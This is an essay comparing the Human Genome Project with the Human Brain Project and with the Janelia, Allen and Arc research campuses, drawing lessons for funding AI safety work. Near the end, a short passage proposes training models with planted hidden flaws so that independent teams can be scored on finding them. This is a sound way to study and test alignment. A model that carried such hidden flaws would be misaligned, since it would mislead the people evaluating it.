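The Human Genome Project is the best-known exception to the poor record of megaprojects. Between 1990 and 2003, hundreds of scientists in six countries read almost all of the human genetic sequence. They finished more than two years early and spent less than the $3 billion planners had told the US Congress to expect. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union backed from 2013 to 2023, promised to simulate a human brain in a computer and never did. The Human Genome Project became a model and the Human Brain Project a warning, even though critics attacked both early on and both left data that scientists still use.

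The genome project was a megaproject in both senses. The brain project received about €607 million (roughly $670 million) over ten years. It would have been a megaproject too if it had received the €1 billion its backers announced.

### Opposition to the genome project

At a symposium in 1986, Walter Gilbert of Harvard estimated that sequencing the human genome would cost $3 billion, or a dollar for each of its three billion letters, or bases. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the figure shocked nearly everyone there. Most molecular biologists worked in small laboratories, and many feared that the project would take money from their grants and crowd out research that tested particular hypotheses.

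The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a panel to study the idea. Its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had published an article about the value of small science the year before, and he told Gitschier, in *Scientist Citizen*, that the article and his appointment were connected. In 1988 the panel endorsed the project but changed the order of work. Scientists would map the genome and improve the technology before sequencing on a large scale. Small laboratories could then use the maps to hunt for disease genes years before anyone finished the sequence.

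The Human Genome Project's official 1990 plan called for about $200 million a year for 15 years, with the sequence complete in 2005. The project's leaders at first avoided calling it "big science" but later took pride in the label.

### Practising on a worm

When the project began, the longest human sequence anyone had read was 67,000 bases, about one part in 45,000 of the genome. Sequencing worked, but it was slow and expensive. Laboratories could read only short pieces of DNA, so they needed maps to show where each piece belonged. A genetic map gives the order of markers along a chromosome, based on how often people inherit them together. A physical map is a set of overlapping pieces of copied DNA whose positions are known, so a laboratory can sequence one piece at a time and put the results in order.

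John Sulston in Cambridge had started a physical map of the genome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1983, and Robert Waterston's group in St. Louis joined him. James Watson, who ran the genome office at NIH, saw their nearly complete map at a 1989 meeting and decided that the human project should copy their methods. By August 1993 the two groups had sequenced more than two million bases of worm DNA. They also helped sequence yeast. Software they tested on worm DNA later assembled human sequences and estimated how reliable each base was.

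The worm sequencing was the most important pilot for the human project, but the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, refused to pay for it in the early 1990s because it had no obvious medical use. Britain's Medical Research Council and NIH paid instead. The trust later became one of the human project's two main funders and chose Sulston to run its new sequencing centre.

Even then, NIH ran a pilot phase before attempting the full human genome. In 1995 it invited groups to compete for grants to sequence about 3% of the genome in total, so that it could compare methods and find out which groups could work at scale.

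The money also grew slowly. American spending rose from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, or about 13% a year before adjusting for inflation, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*. The government spent less than half of the total in the first nine of the 14 budget years, through 1998. The centres therefore had time to train people and fix their methods before the most expensive work began.

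### Targets anyone could check

The Human Genome Project's leaders could measure progress in markers, bases, errors and dollars. In *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American side, compared the project's targets with its results.

| Measure | Target | Result | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
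| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
| Sequencing capacity | 500 million bases a year | More than 1,400 million | November 2002 |
| Cost per finished base | Under $0.25 | Under $0.09 | November 2002 |
| Common variations mapped | 100,000 | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
| Gene-containing sequence finished | 95% | 99% | April 2003 |

A sequence counted as finished only if it had fewer than one error in 10,000 bases. At nine cents each, three billion finished bases would cost $270 million, less than a tenth of Gilbert's estimate. If the centres had started over at their 2002 capacity, they could have sequenced the genome in a little over two years. Improving the technology first was therefore a much better use of the early budget than reading as many bases as possible.

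The table makes the project look a little more successful than it was. Its leaders often revised their five-year plans, so they set some of these targets when they already knew roughly what they could achieve. The final cost of $2.7 billion, in 1991 dollars, also covers only American spending. The Wellcome Trust paid for Sulston's centre, one of the largest in the world, and other governments paid for their own centres. But the American money funded much more than one human sequence, including maps, new technology, the genomes of several other species and research on ethics.

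As costs fell, the leaders of the Human Genome Project concentrated the sequencing in fewer centres. Twenty centres contributed to the sequence, but in 1999 the project came to rely on the five largest and most technically advanced, four in the United States and one in Britain. By then, the leaders had several years of evidence about which centres could do the work.

### Daily data release

In February 1996, the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to put every assembled stretch of at least 2,000 bases online automatically, with daily release as the standard. Biologists normally kept data to themselves until they published a paper, and the project's previous rule had allowed a six-month delay. Sulston and Waterston had already tried rapid release with the worm. Rapid release let laboratories spot one another's mistakes and avoid sequencing the same DNA twice. It also made genes of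 unknown function harder to patent, because their sequences were already public.

Not every centre released its data daily, as the rule required. A month before the Bermuda meeting, St. Louis was releasing data every night but Sulston's centre only once a week, and the heads of some other centres never tried to meet the daily standard. Germany, France and Japan had policies that conflicted with the rule and needed exceptions. Maxson Jones and colleagues attribute the rule's adoption partly to the power of NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. A funder with less influence might not have persuaded competing laboratories to share so quickly.

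### The race with Celera

In 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced that a new company would sequence the genome before the public project did. The company, soon named Celera Genomics, planned to sell subscriptions to its database, release data every three months and patent some genes. Sceptics asked why taxpayers should keep paying for something that industry could do faster. The public project survived, partly because researchers around the world were already using its data. The two sides agreed to declare the race a tie in 2000 and published their draft sequences in 2001.

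If a company would soon have produced the same sequence, much of what the public project added was free access. Celera restricted the use of genes it had sequenced first until the public project sequenced them again, up to two years later. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on the genes by about 20% to 30%, and that the effect persisted after the restrictions ended.

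She compares what happened with a world in which the same genes had always been public. This leaves out any benefit from Celera sequencing some of them sooner or pushing the public centres to work faster. Celera may have done good overall, but the estimate is still strong evidence that a public version of a tool can be worth paying for when a private one exists.

### What finishing meant, and what it was worth

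The draft of June 2000 covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. The 2003 version covered 99% and had fewer than 400. The remaining gaps were in regions that the technology of the time could not read reliably. In 2022 another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, published the first gapless sequence of every human chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023. The parts that had been missing made up about 8% of the whole genome.

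The Human Genome Project met its goal partly because the goal left out the parts of the genome that were hardest to sequence. This was sensible because those parts seemed to contain very few genes, and waiting for them would have delayed the official finish by nearly two decades. But the choice depended on everyone being able to see exactly what was missing.

Claims about the project's economic returns are much less exact. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* cites an estimate by the research firm Battelle that genomics had generated nearly $1 trillion of economic output by 2012, or $178 for every dollar spent on the project. The $178 figure divides a whole industry's output by the cost of one early project, without accounting for what companies and governments later spent to produce that output or what the industry would have produced if Celera had supplied the sequence instead. The Congressional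 Office of Technology Assessment supported the project in 1988 but wrote that its economic effects were too uncertain to justify it "purely as an economic investment". The growth in the number of known human disease genes, from fewer than 100 in 1990 to more than 1,400 in 2003, is a better sign of the project's value, though scientists would have found some of those genes anyway.

### A promise to simulate the brain

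Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had led a smaller simulation project called Blue Brain since 2005. It modelled a column of about 100,000 neurons in rat cortex. In a 2009 talk he said scientists could simulate all 86 billion neurons of the human brain within ten years. He also expected the work to lead to new drugs, faster computers and a better understanding of disorders such as Alzheimer's disease.

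The European Commission was then looking for "flagship" projects of about €1 billion each to help European industry catch up in new technologies. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a secret jury of 25 experts, perhaps including only one neuroscientist, chose Markram's proposal and one on graphene from six finalists. Christoph Ebell, later the brain project's executive director, said applicants and officials had encouraged each other to promise more and more. The project started in October 2013 with more than 110 institutions.

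Descriptions of the Human Brain Project's goal varied. Markram described a simulated brain, while the grant proposal listed building computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately" emulating the brain's computational abilities. Other documents added treatments for disease and new kinds of computer. A team could make progress on one of these aims without advancing another, and there was no common measure of the project's overall progress.

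There was no agreed test of whether a simulation had succeeded. A model with 86 billion neurons might run on a computer and still behave nothing like a brain. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) pointed out that scientists lacked a detailed map of the connections between neurons and had not formulated biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. Other critics compared the plan to copying a computer's hardware atom by atom in the hope of understanding its software.

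The hardware was not ready either. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, a brochure from the end of the project, links the original aim of large, detailed simulations to a future generation of supercomputers. It gives 2024 and 2025 as the expected dates for the first two European machines, both after the project closed.

### The revolt of 2014

In the spring of 2014, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee planned the project's much larger second phase. They removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception, from the core programme. Eighteen laboratories left. Markram later said the dispute was about how to divide the money.

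On July 7, a group of 154 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the Commission, as Bio-IT World reported in *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). More than 800 people eventually signed, including Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn, and Peter Dayan, a leading theorist of learning. In the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), the signatories objected to the project's narrow approach and poor governance and wanted the Commission to review both before renewing the project's funding. If the review didn't meet their conditions, they wanted the money to go to other neuroscience, preferably through grants to individual researchers.

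Many of the signatories had a stake in the dispute, because they could have applied for those grants. According to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project's members replied that the letter divided the field, but they acknowledged that the concerns were important and invited the critics to discuss them.

The signatories could also damage the project's funding. The Commission planned to supply only about €430 million for the core project, and most of the rest of the €1 billion was to come from scientists who won money from national funders and then joined as partners. The signatories pledged not to apply for these partnerships unless the Commission met their demands.

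The project's board agreed to mediation. A committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project published its report in March 2015, and all but two members sided with the critics on nearly every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed money among the institutions, and that this board had funded projects belonging to Markram and several other members. Markram also reported to the advisory boards and sat on all of them. The committee called the plan to simulate a whole brain "overly ambitious" (PsyPost, *After years of conflict huge project could help scientists decipher the brain*) but supported the work on software and data.

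The Commission carried out its own review at about the same time. FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015), a project presentation to funders that September, called the review positive. Science|Business covered it under the headline *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*. Reviewers could praise the work done so far and still demand changes, but it would have been harder to describe the review so differently if the project had had a countable measure of progress, like the Human Genome Project's finished bases.

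The board had already voted in February to dissolve the three-person executive committee and take over its powers. The project then brought cognitive neuroscience back through an open competition, with a planned budget of €8.9 million. It also agreed to make all its groups reapply for money every two years.

### The turn to EBRAINS

From 2016 the Human Brain Project concentrated on six computing platforms, which covered subjects from brain simulation to robotics and were largely separate at first. In its last three years the project joined them into EBRAINS, an online service where researchers can find brain data, run models and use supercomputers.

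Defenders of the Human Brain Project can cite many results. Its scientists mapped more than 200 areas of the human brain and found six previously unknown ones. They helped develop spinal implants that let some paralysed people walk, and computer chips that imitate neurons. A trial called EPINOV recruited 356 people in France to test whether a model of each patient's brain could help surgeons treat epilepsy. By September 2023, the project had produced more than 3,000 publications, and EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users.

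Five experts reviewed the project for the Commission in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that it had changed brain research and built the infrastructure it promised. It exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. Those targets are reasonable for a software service, but they measure little about how well anyone understands the brain. The experts acknowledged that scientists still do not fully understand it, and the results of the epilepsy trial were not yet available.

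Critics accept many of the individual results but think they add up to too little. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* quotes Yves Frégnac, who by then belonged to the project, as seeing only "bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, said he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. But John Ngai, who runs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, called EBRAINS a valuable tool.

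Accounts of the cost also differ. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but according to the project's brochure, that total includes contributions from partners. Scientific American gives the EU's share as €406 million, which fits the original plan for the core. If that figure is right, the EU paid about 94% of what it had planned, while everyone else contributed about €201 million, less than half of what the plan required. The boycott may explain part of this shortfall. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that national agencies were already reluctant to become partners.

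EBRAINS nearly lost its funding. The Commission rejected an application for €38 million in March 2023, reopened the competition in June and then awarded the money for work until 2026. The genome project's data, by contrast, went into existing public databases that did not depend on the project's survival.

### Six differences

| | Human Genome Project | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A sequence of set length and accuracy | A simulated brain, research tools, treatments and new computers |
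| Method at the start | Worked, but too slowly and expensively | Modelled a small piece of rat cortex, with disputed value |
| Milestones | Markers, bases, errors and cost per base | Platforms, publications and, later, numbers of users |
| Authority | Mostly with funders, who ran competitions between centres | With three directors, until 2015 |
| Consent of the field | Opposition before the start, which helped to reshape the plan | A revolt nine months after the start |
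| Partial results | Each stretch of DNA was useful within days | Maps and software were useful, but part of a simulation was much less so |

Opposition alone is a poor guide to which project was sound. The brain project's supporters noted that biologists had attacked the genome project too, but the objections were different. The genome project's critics mostly thought it would cost too much and take money from better research, while Frégnac and Laurent doubted that the brain project's central method could produce understanding at any level of funding.

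The projects differ more clearly in whether early work could be repeated than in the scale of the task. When the genome project began, geneticists could read 67,000 bases, and sequencing the next 67,000 was much the same job, apart from some awkward regions. One of the brain project's most detailed models, of part of the hippocampus, has about 5 million neurons, or one in 17,000 of those in the brain. That is a larger fraction of the brain than 67,000 bases are of the genome, but connecting the model to the rest of the brain raises new scientific questions at each step.

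Both projects concentrated authority. In the genome project, two funders paid for most of the human sequencing and could impose rules on everyone else. They compared the centres' performance before giving much of the work to five of them. The brain project's directors, by contrast, had control from the start and could fund their own laboratories.

Scientific American blamed the Human Brain Project's troubles on the European Commission's secretive way of choosing and supervising its flagships. But the graphene project was chosen in the same competition and caused little controversy. It had a looser network of leaders and the narrower job of turning a known material into products. This suggests that the Commission's procedures were not enough to cause the trouble, although better ones might have prevented it.

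The BRAIN Initiative also began in 2013 and met similar scepticism, but its organizers put it on hold while 15 experts spent a year holding public workshops to decide what it should do. They settled on developing new tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, and on giving grants to many competing teams. The Human Brain Project's mediation served some of the same purposes, but it came only after 18 laboratories had left.

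If the Human Brain Project had promised only an atlas of 200 brain areas and a shared computing service, people would probably remember it as a moderate success, but it might have received much less money. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that anyone would have funded it without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". This is a problem for honest applicants, because a promise ambitious enough to win a grant can make good work look like failure ten years later.

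These two cases suggest causes but don't prove any. People compare them because one has a reputation for success and the other for failure. All six differences favour the genome project, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The brain may also be a much harder subject than the genome. Even with perfect governance, Markram's plan would probably have failed to produce a simulation of a human brain by 2023.

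### Is any safety problem as measurable as a sequenced base?

Anyone can count sequenced bases, and a second laboratory can check each one. Among AI safety projects, the Great Refactor comes closest to being this easy to measure and check. Its planners can count the lines of code translated, and Rust's compiler catches most memory errors automatically. The price is also similar, at 98 cents a line compared with Gilbert's dollar a base. The project could start with a few small libraries, track the cost per line and expand only when that cost fell. Each finished library would be useful whether or not the rest followed. The weak point is checking that the old and new programs behave the same way, which is harder than sequencing a piece of DNA again. A shared dataset for detecting disease outbreaks would also have samples that can be counted, and it would be useful before it was complete.

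Alignment has nothing comparable. Researchers have no agreed unit for how much of a model they have explained. Evaluators can count the tests a model passes, but a model that passes them all may still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested.

One partial substitute would be to train models with hidden flaws and count how many of the flaws an independent team can find. Researchers could score the team accurately because they would know which flaws they had planted. They could start with small models, as geneticists started with the worm. The worm was good practice because its DNA consists of the same four bases as human DNA, but flaws that researchers plant in a small model may have much less in common with those that arise on their own in a large one.

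A donor could therefore copy the genome project's design today for a project on code or data. An alignment laboratory would start closer to the brain project's position, so its first grant might be better spent on a year of open workshops, like the BRAIN Initiative's, to decide what would count as success.

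## Privately funded research campuses: Janelia, the Allen Institute and Arc

A donor who cannot define success in alignment could instead pay good scientists for many years and let them decide what to work on. Private donors have founded several American biology campuses on this idea, and among the best known are Janelia near Washington, the Allen Institute in Seattle and the Arc Institute in Palo Alto. These three took between two and eight years to produce something that many other scientists could use, and the reasons for the difference matter to anyone planning a campus for AI safety.

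### Janelia's small laboratories

In 2001 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), whose scientists did well in Azoulay and colleagues' study, supported about 300 researchers at universities and other institutes. It considered adding 60 more but decided instead to build its own campus, Janelia, in Virginia. Physics Today put HHMI's commitment at about $500 million.

Gerald Rubin, a geneticist, took over the planning in 2002 and became Janelia's first director. According to its official history, his team studied the most productive years of AT&T's Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Both had small groups whose leaders still did experiments, internal funding, excellent shared facilities and little tenure. In Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, Rubin called the two labs' results "offscale" even compared with those of the best private institutions.

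HHMI settled these rules before it chose two research topics in 2004, when construction was already under way. The topics were how circuits of nerve cells process information, and new ways of making and analysing images. The campus opened in 2006 with ten group leaders and six fellows, as Yajnik reported in *HHMI Looking for Farm Hands*. The plan limited each group to six people.

Janelia pays for all of its scientists' research and bars them from seeking outside grants. Under the terms it set out in 2019, a new group leader received five years of funding and two laboratory staff. Those who passed a review got another five years and a larger group. Senior leaders had seven-year terms, renewable once. Nobody has tenure, yet many recruits gave up tenured university jobs to come, according to *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019), by Rubin and HHMI president Erin O'Shea.

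Small groups were good at inventing tools but often could not make them reliable and plentiful enough for others to use. Janelia therefore set up project teams, which have more professional staff and a different style of management. These teams are much like FROs inside a campus. One develops GCaMP, a family of proteins that glow more brightly when a nerve cell is active. By 2019 scientists had cited the three main GCaMP papers more than 3,600 times.

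Another team, FlyEM, maps the connections between a fruit fly's nerve cells. In 2024 a Princeton-led consortium used images taken at Janelia to complete a map of all 54.5 million connections in a fly's brain. FlyEM has since mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, as Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes.

By 2019 Janelia had more than 350 scientists. About 190 of them worked in 41 small laboratories, an average of four to five each, and most of the rest worked in project teams and shared facilities. An undated Janelia flyer lists about 600 employees in total and an annual budget of $130 million.

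### When 15 years became seven

Rubin and O'Shea found that Janelia was slowly becoming more conventional. Unless managers resisted, scientists continued successful programmes and focused more on individual credit than on risky joint work. In 2019 HHMI responded by giving each research area 15 years and choosing later areas through open competitions. Rubin and O'Shea reasoned that a successful area would by then attract other funders, and one that had made little progress should close.

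The first 15-year programme, on how the brain produces thought, began in 2019. Janelia chose the second, on how cells work inside living tissue, after a competition (Janelia, 2020). It was due to start in September 2022, and Janelia had announced the first group leaders by then (Janelia, 2022).

In June 2026 Janelia decided to close both programmes before either reaches 15 years and concentrate on *Danionella*, a tiny fish. Its brain is visible throughout its life because it has transparent skin and no top to its skull. The number of scientists working on the fish should rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to Michigan Public's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). O'Shea said she would be "ecstatic" if the scientists understood one complex behaviour, such as swimming in schools, within ten years.

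Six to eight laboratories that study mice and other rodents have to leave Janelia. Each has about three years to finish its work and will receive $1 million to help it move, according to The Transmitter's *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*. Janelia offered other groups the chance to switch to the new projects. Two departing scientists said anonymously that they felt betrayed. One explained that four or five years had been enough to set up long experiments but not to publish the results. Because Janelia bars outside funding, its scientists also can't show a new employer a record of winning grants.

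Rubin said the programmes employed first-rate scientists but did work that could have happened elsewhere. He and O'Shea had called this the "deletion test" in 2019: would anyone else have done the same work in the same period? The test is sensible for a funder with unusual freedom, but it can penalize success, because other laboratories will soon enter a field that Janelia makes popular. The closures also show that long-term funding lasts only as long as the people who control it are willing to continue. HHMI could easily have afforded to do so, having announced a $500 million, ten-year programme for AI in biology, centred at Janelia, only two years earlier.

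### The Allen Institute's first dataset

The Allen Institute began with a product, an atlas of the mouse brain that would show where each gene is active. Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, committed $100 million to brain research in September 2003, according to the Allen Institute's *Paul G. Allen Commits $100 Million to Brain Research* (2003). Choi's *Scientists welcome billionaire's brain project* reports that the institute had been in development for two years and expected to finish the atlas in five years or less.

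Making the atlas was closer to manufacturing than to ordinary university research. For each gene, staff treated thin slices of mouse brain with a probe that marked the cells where the gene was active, photographed the slices and put the images online. Because the steps hardly changed from gene to gene, the institute could automate much of the work and measure its progress by counting the genes it had finished.

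The first employees had three-year contracts and no promise of a job afterwards. Paul Wohnoutka, who helped build the automated laboratory, recalled in the Allen Institute's *Solving the mysteries of bioscience* that he had expected perhaps 30 people to do the job and then leave. The team grew to about 65 and finished on schedule in 2006. Drug Discovery News reported a cost of $41 million for more than 21,000 genes, or roughly $2,000 per gene.

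The atlas was free from the start. Other scientists have cited its 2007 *Nature* paper several thousand times, so it clearly met a need. The project's cost and duration were within the usual range for an FRO, but it had about twice as many staff as the largest FROs.

After its first atlas succeeded, the institute made more. In 2012 Allen gave $300 million for the first four years of a ten-year plan to study how the brain handles information, beginning with vision in mice. This goal was much less definite than making an atlas. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who came to lead the research, and the institute's chief executive, Allan Jones, defended the approach in a 2016 article. According to GeekWire, they argued that a professor working with one student and one postdoctoral researcher could not master anything as complicated as the brain.

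The plan produced large public collections of recordings and descriptions of cell types. In 2025 the institute and its partners at Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Neuroscientists still lack a general explanation of how a brain produces behaviour, which is why HHMI is now investing in research on a fish. Like the Human Brain Project, the Allen Institute has therefore been more successful at collecting data than at gaining the understanding it hoped the data would bring.

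Allen died in October 2018, but the institute continued. It had almost 500 employees by about then. In December 2026 its website listed seven "science accelerators", with brain science now only one of them alongside immunology, synthetic biology and others. Allen Institute's *Meet the SIPE team* describes a group of engineers who build robots and instruments for several accelerators, so the industrial side of the first project has survived several changes of topic. (The Allen Institute for AI is a separate organization.)

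### Arc's mixture of freedom and engineering

Arc's founders tried to combine independent scientists with professional teams like the Allen Institute's. The biochemist Silvana Konermann, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, chief executive of Stripe, launched Arc in December 2021. Stanford University (2021) reported that donors would contribute more than $650 million. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who also supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, so the largest donors to AI safety already have some experience with this model.

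Arc Institute's three founders had worked on Fast Grants, which gave scientists money quickly during the Covid pandemic. Nearly 80% of the recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend all their funding freely. Arc therefore gave its core investigators renewable eight-year terms and let them choose their own topics. Each receives a guaranteed budget for a laboratory of up to 18 people, according to Arc Institute's *Arc's Scientific Community*. That is about three times the size of Janelia's original groups.

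Arc's core investigators can also hold posts, including tenured ones, at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco. Investigators with these posts have another position to go to if Arc changes direction, an option Janelia's group leaders lack. Arc's partnerships with the universities let its laboratories take PhD students without Arc running a university itself.

Five technology centres at Arc employ professional staff in areas such as machine learning and genome engineering. These staff develop methods with the investigators and work on two large projects that Arc's leaders have chosen. One is to predict how human cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, and the other is to find the causes of Alzheimer's disease. Investigators follow their own interests while the centres work towards shared goals, so Arc can manage the two groups differently.

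Arc hired investigators slowly. It announced its ninth, the neurologist John Pluvinage, in autumn 2025, almost four years after it opened. By late 2026 it had 14 investigator laboratories and more than 400 people. The founders had said they would grow Arc gradually through 2025 to build a lasting culture.

Arc took just as long to build its management team. Its first chief operating officer left in February 2022, two months after the launch. In 2026 Arc appointed its first chief scientific officer, Megan van Overbeek, and said this gave it a full leadership team. It has also had to look for a new chief technology officer, although Dave Burke took the job only in October 2024. In 2024 Arc paid its chief operating officer $1.14 million, more than four times what it paid Konermann, its executive director. The Great Refactor's budget of $200,000 for each executive looks low by comparison.

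### What happened to the $650 million

Arc's tax filings show how gradually an institute can spend a large commitment. The figures come from ProPublica's *Arc Research Institute*.

| Year | Contributions received | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15.4 million | $6.5 million |
| 2022 | $97.4 million | $32.8 million |
| 2023 | $53.0 million | $64.2 million |
| 2024 | $120.4 million | $82.8 million |
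| Total | $286.2 million | $186.3 million |

Three years after the launch, Arc had recorded less than half of the $650 million as contributions, and its spending equaled 29% of the $650 million. Its net assets at the end of 2024 were $101 million, enough for about 15 months at that year's rate of spending. Arc's eight-year terms therefore depend on whether donors keep giving, whereas HHMI can pay for Janelia from its endowment.

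Ransohoff priced an Arc Institute at $150 million a year, nearly twice what Arc spent in 2024. Arc has grown since then, so the figure may be right for 2026, but a donor founding a similar institute would not need that much a year in its first few years. Ransohoff works at Collison's company, which may help explain why she chose Arc as her example of a good use of money.

### Arc's results and its predictions

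Arc has already published tools that other scientists can use. Evo 2 is an AI model that learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Arc trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes, and it can predict the effects of some genetic changes and propose new sequences. The Evo 2 paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026) quotes a director at NVIDIA who says Evo 2 "fundamentally advanced our understanding of biological systems", but NVIDIA is one of Arc's partners. Arc's scientists also developed bridge recombinases, which can insert, reverse or remove long pieces of DNA.

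The plan for a "virtual cell" is much less certain. Arc hopes to build a model that predicts how diseased cells would respond to a treatment, so that scientists could search for drugs on a computer first. Arc Institute announced that donors to TED's Audacious Project are helping it run more than a billion cell experiments to train the model. Arc's job advertisement *Chief Technology Officer* includes the line "Build the AI model that cures major human diseases!"

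So far, Arc has released a first model, called State, and the data from its early experiments. In 2025 it also held a public contest to predict how cells respond to genetic changes, and more than 1,200 teams submitted results. The organizers conceded in Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that such models did not yet consistently do better than simple methods. The whole field has this problem. According to Valence Labs, in *Virtual Cell @ ICLR*, a study in *Nature Methods* compared several of these models and found that none beat deliberately simple alternatives.

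The contest also had scoring problems. Some entrants raised their scores just by changing the scale or spread of their predictions, and a few of these tricks made random data score better than the leading models (gmdbioinformatics, *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, 2025). Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, praised Arc for trying but agreed that the scoring had substantial problems. Arc changed the task for the following year, so entrants have to predict responses in six types of cell without any examples of how those cells respond (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026).

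Arc deserves credit for running a public test, admitting that the results were disappointing and trying again. Safety researchers who want a measurable target for alignment will probably have to do the same, because a score that people can raise without solving the problem would mislead funders and scientists.

### How long each campus took

| | Janelia | Allen Institute | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
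| Decision or public commitment of money | 2001 | September 2003 | December 2021 |
| Research under way on site | 2006 (5 years) | 2003 to 2004 (within a year) | 2022 (within a year) |
| First widely useful product | Improved GCaMP, 2009 (8 years) | Mouse brain atlas, 2006 (3 years) | First Evo model and bridge recombinases, 2024 (2 to 3 years) |
| Approximately full size | 350 scientists by 2019 (18 years or less) | Almost 500 staff by about 2018 (15 years) | More than 400 people in 2026 (5 years, still growing) |

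The starting dates are not quite comparable, because HHMI made its decision before any planning, whereas the Allen Institute's public announcement followed two years of planning. Counting from 2001 in both cases, the Allen Institute took five years to produce its atlas, and Janelia took eight to produce a comparably popular tool.

Three circumstances explain most of the remaining difference. HHMI had to build a campus in the countryside, with flats and a guest house as well as laboratories, before its scientists could move in. Arc could draw on three nearby universities from the start. The Allen Institute knew exactly what it was going to make, and the methods already existed.

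Arc's growth is a rough check on the earlier model of a growing laboratory, which assumed that the number of managers could double every 18 months. Cause IQ lists 51 employees for 2022, and reaching 400 by late 2026 means doubling about every 16 to 18 months. The figure of 400 may include students and university employees, so Arc's own staff may have grown more slowly. Arc also had a famous founder, well-paid managers and some of the world's best biology departments nearby, and few new institutes would have all of these.

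### Institutes that closed

People study these three campuses because they are well known, which is partly because they survived. Few people now suggest copying Interval Research, a technology laboratory in Palo Alto that Paul Allen also funded. It opened in 1992 with a planned $100 million over ten years, and he closed it in 2000.

Good science does not guarantee an institute's survival either. The Swiss drug company Roche supported the Basel Institute for Immunology for about three decades and gave its scientists great freedom. Susumu Tonegawa won a Nobel Prize for his discovery there of how the body makes so many different antibodies. Roche still closed the institute in 2000 and replaced it with a centre for medical genomics. An institute with one donor can close whenever that donor's priorities change. Janelia's departing scientists have also been affected by such a change, though less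 severely.

None of the campuses had a control group. HHMI came closest, since it could have spent Janelia's money on 60 more university scientists, but it did not set up a comparison. Azoulay and colleagues' results suggest that those scientists would probably have done excellent work too. Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia did things nobody else would have done, but Rubin was its director and O'Shea was the president of HHMI. They also admitted that the importance of Janelia's tools would not be clear for another decade, and that comparing them with ordinary university research would be difficult even then.

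Most of the other evidence also comes from the institutes. Their records are reliable for facts such as staff numbers and how many laboratories ordered a dye, but less reliable on why something worked. In their own histories, institutes are also more likely to mention deadlines they met than ones they missed.

### What an AI safety campus could copy

Shared technical staff are probably the most useful feature for an AI safety campus to copy. Janelia started with small laboratories and then found that it needed such staff, the Allen Institute was built around them, and Arc planned for them from the start. In 2019, three-quarters of Janelia's researchers with six-figure salaries were not group leaders, so people could have a good career there without running a laboratory. The campus could employ engineers to run its computers, train small models for experiments and maintain software that all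 its researchers use. Many of these engineers could come from ordinary technology companies.

Long-term funding would also help, particularly with the slow interpretability research that companies may no longer want to support. A campus with as many staff as Janelia and The Great Refactor's cost per person would need about $274 million a year, roughly twice Janelia's budget. An endowment paying out 5% a year would have to hold about $5.5 billion to guarantee that amount. Anthropic's founders could afford this if they kept their pledges. A donor who gave less could still protect scientists against a change of plan by writing three years' notice and moving costs into each scientist's contract.

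Janelia's very small groups would be harder to copy because they need so many leaders. At Janelia's average group size, 320 researchers would need about 57 group leaders, slightly more than the 54 managers in the earlier growth model. At Arc's maximum group size, they would need only about 18. But Arc took nearly five years to reach 14 laboratories, and it works in biology, which has far more experienced scientists than AI safety.

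A young field could ease this shortage by appointing younger leaders. About a fifth of Janelia's group leaders came straight from graduate school, and Rubin and O'Shea were pleased with them and wanted more. But such people rarely put themselves forward, so managers had to seek them out. This worked at Janelia, where senior scientists could advise the new leaders and each new leader supervised only two people. A new AI safety campus might have to borrow senior advisers from companies or universities for the first few years.

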